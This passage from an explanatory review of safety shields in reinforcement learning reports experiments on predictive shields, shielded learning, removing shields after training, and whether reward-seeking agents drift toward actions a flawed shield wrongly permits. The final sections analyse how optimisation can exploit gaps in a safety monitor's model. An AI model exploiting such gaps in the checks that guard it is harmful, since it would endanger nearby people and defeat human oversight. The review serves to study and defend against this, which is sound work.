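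This is good evidence that some of the performance lost to shielding is avoidable. However, each test involved only one other driver, and the method assumes that the robot can accurately observe that driver's position and past actions. Hu and colleagues say that interactions with several people would need faster computation.

### Choosing among safe actions

When a post-shield blocks an action, it often substitutes a fixed one, such as stopping. A robot whose usual route is blocked may then stop in front of the obstacle forever. Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025), in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, choose the replacement by its later value:

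1. The shield checks whether the agent's policy is safe for the next N steps. If it is, the agent proceeds.
2. Otherwise, the shield copies the agent's learned estimates of future reward for all states within N + 1 steps.
3. It simulates many moves in this area with unsafe actions replaced, and updates the copied estimates.
4. The agent usually takes the action with the highest new estimate, after a final safety check. Occasionally it tries a random action, to escape from loops.

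The two test environments were small grids that had changed since training. In one, new obstacles blocked the learned route. In the other, a gate on the route stayed closed until the third time step. The table gives the average number of steps to the goal, relative to the shortest safe route.

| Method | New obstacles | Closed gate |
|---|---|---|
| Shield that always substitutes stopping | never arrived | 1.00 |
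| Predictive shield, N = 0 | never arrived | 1.07 |
| Predictive shield, N = 1 | 1.06 | 1.06 |
| Predictive shield, N = 2 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| Agent retrained in the changed grid | 1.00 | 1.35 |

Looking one step further ahead was enough to get the robot past the obstacles. The simple shield did best at the gate only because the gate soon opened. With new obstacles, increasing N from 1 to 2 raised the computing time per step from 1.15 to 1.76 seconds.

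The method does not yet handle moving obstacles. Jin and colleagues point out that an obstacle moving one cell per step could be in any of 25 cells after three steps, which is more than half of their grids. So a single person could cause the freezing robot problem in a space this small.

### Learning under a shield

In experiments, agents that a shield keeps from taking risks often learn faster than unshielded agents. In one experiment in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a drone had to deliver a package while avoiding a second drone. Avoiding the second drone was the hard part of the task, and the shield handled it, assuming that the second drone was trying to cause a collision. Over five runs, the shielded agent had no violations and learned in a fraction of the time the unshielded agent took. The unshielded agent eventually earned a similar reward, but only after many collisions.

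Carr and colleagues report that an agent choosing actions at random in a maze with hidden traps crashed after about 12 steps on average. With a shield, it could not crash and reached the goal after about 47 steps, so it experienced the reward for success much earlier. In another task, an unshielded agent learned to stay in a corner that the patrolling robots could not reach, and never set off for the goal. Penalties for collisions can therefore also cause an agent to freeze.

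The survey's second experiment shows what happens when the shield is too strict. A drone flew among buildings, and in each cell the wind had a 5% chance of pushing it off course. The shield kept the risk of a crash within 20 steps at or below a threshold.

| Shield | Route the agent learned | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | shortest and narrowest, close to the buildings | relatively high risk of a crash |
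| Threshold 0.05 or 0.03 | between the buildings, slightly farther from them | fastest learning and highest reward |
| Threshold 0 | all the way around a building | no risk in the model, lower final reward |

Permitting a small risk therefore gave better results than either extreme. In these experiments, though, the shield's model matched the simulator, and there was room for a detour. If a shield permits no crossing, the corridor robot gets no experience of crossing to learn from.

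Worst-case shields also helped in newer experiments by Pranger and Könighofer. The shielded agent quickly learned to get past an adversary to its goal, while the unshielded agent never learned to avoid being caught.

### Removing the shield after training

If a shield is too strict for daily use, a designer might use it only during training. But Alshiekh and colleagues warned that an agent can learn to rely on its shield. Carr and colleagues tested this on six simulated tasks by switching off the shield after 1,000 of 5,000 training episodes, either suddenly or gradually, by lowering the probability of applying it. The table gives the average number of violations across the tasks.

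| Training | Violations during training | Violations after training |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Shield removed suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield removed gradually | 27 | 5 |

Gradually removing the shield worked well because the agent occasionally experienced the penalty for unsafe actions while the shield still blocked most of them. Carr and colleagues suggest removing the shield when a violation is unfortunate but not critical to safety. Near people, even the five remaining violations could cause injuries.

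Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022), in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, got the opposite result with a two-player version of the computer game Snake. In most of their experiments, when agents played without a shield, those that had trained with one were less safe than those that had not. In one experiment, the agent that trained without a shield won 870 of 1,000 unshielded games, while the one that trained with an ordinary shield won 698. Penalising the agent during training for each action the shield blocked raised this to at most 776. With a shield during play, all the agents won between 906 and 925 games.

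The results probably differ because Carr's agents kept training after the shield was removed and could learn from their violations, while the Snake agents played without further training. Neither study supports removing the shield from a robot near people, because the violations it learned from would be accidents.

### Whether training finds a shield's errors

A sound shield protects people whatever the agent was rewarded for. But when the model of people omits something they do, the agent's policy determines how often it enters dangerous states that the shield wrongly permits.

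Training may draw the agent towards actions that the shield wrongly permits, because these may well save time by passing close to people. Suppose the shield permits 20 actions at each decision, each has an independent 1% chance of being wrongly permitted, and the wrongly permitted actions are always the fastest. An agent that chooses at random takes a wrongly permitted action in 1% of decisions. An agent that always chooses the fastest action takes a wrongly permitted one whenever the 20 include any, which happens in 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%, of decisions.

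Penalties for collisions discourage risky actions only if collisions happen in training. If the simulator uses the same human model as the shield, and that model assumes people never run, the agent is never penalised for crossing in front of a runner. Training among real people helps little when accidents are rare. Suppose an action saves 5 seconds but causes a collision once in 500,000 encounters. An agent that maximises its average reward will prefer this action unless the penalty for a collision exceeds the reward for saving 2.5 million seconds. The agent would also have to hit somebody before it could learn about the penalty from experience.

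The drone experiment fits the first half of the argument. When the threshold rose from 0 to 0.03, the agent switched to the riskier route that the shield now permitted. Similarly, when Könighofer and colleagues rewarded one Snake agent for winning, it learned under every shield to cut off its opponent instead of keeping its distance and collecting apples. But these shields used accurate models of their simulated worlds, so the agents were taking risks that the designers had accepted, not exploiting errors in the models.

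The driving experiment with 18 people comes closer to testing whether training for reward draws an agent towards a shield's errors. The designers tuned the shield's settings for bold driving around simulated people, and those settings proved unsafe with real people. However, the agent had not learned to exploit the shield. None of these studies tests the question directly, although such a test may exist elsewhere.

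Researchers could test in simulation whether training makes an agent take actions that the shield wrongly permits more often. Pranger and Könighofer's software generates the shield's model automatically from the simulated environment. An experimenter could delete one behaviour from that model, such as moving two cells at once, but leave it in the simulator, then compare how often a trained agent and an agent choosing at random among the permitted actions take a wrongly permitted one. Training another agent in a simulator that also lacks the behaviour would show how much the penalties help. If training does increase these errors, a hospital would have to measure its shield's failure rate again after every retraining, even if its visitors behaved as before.
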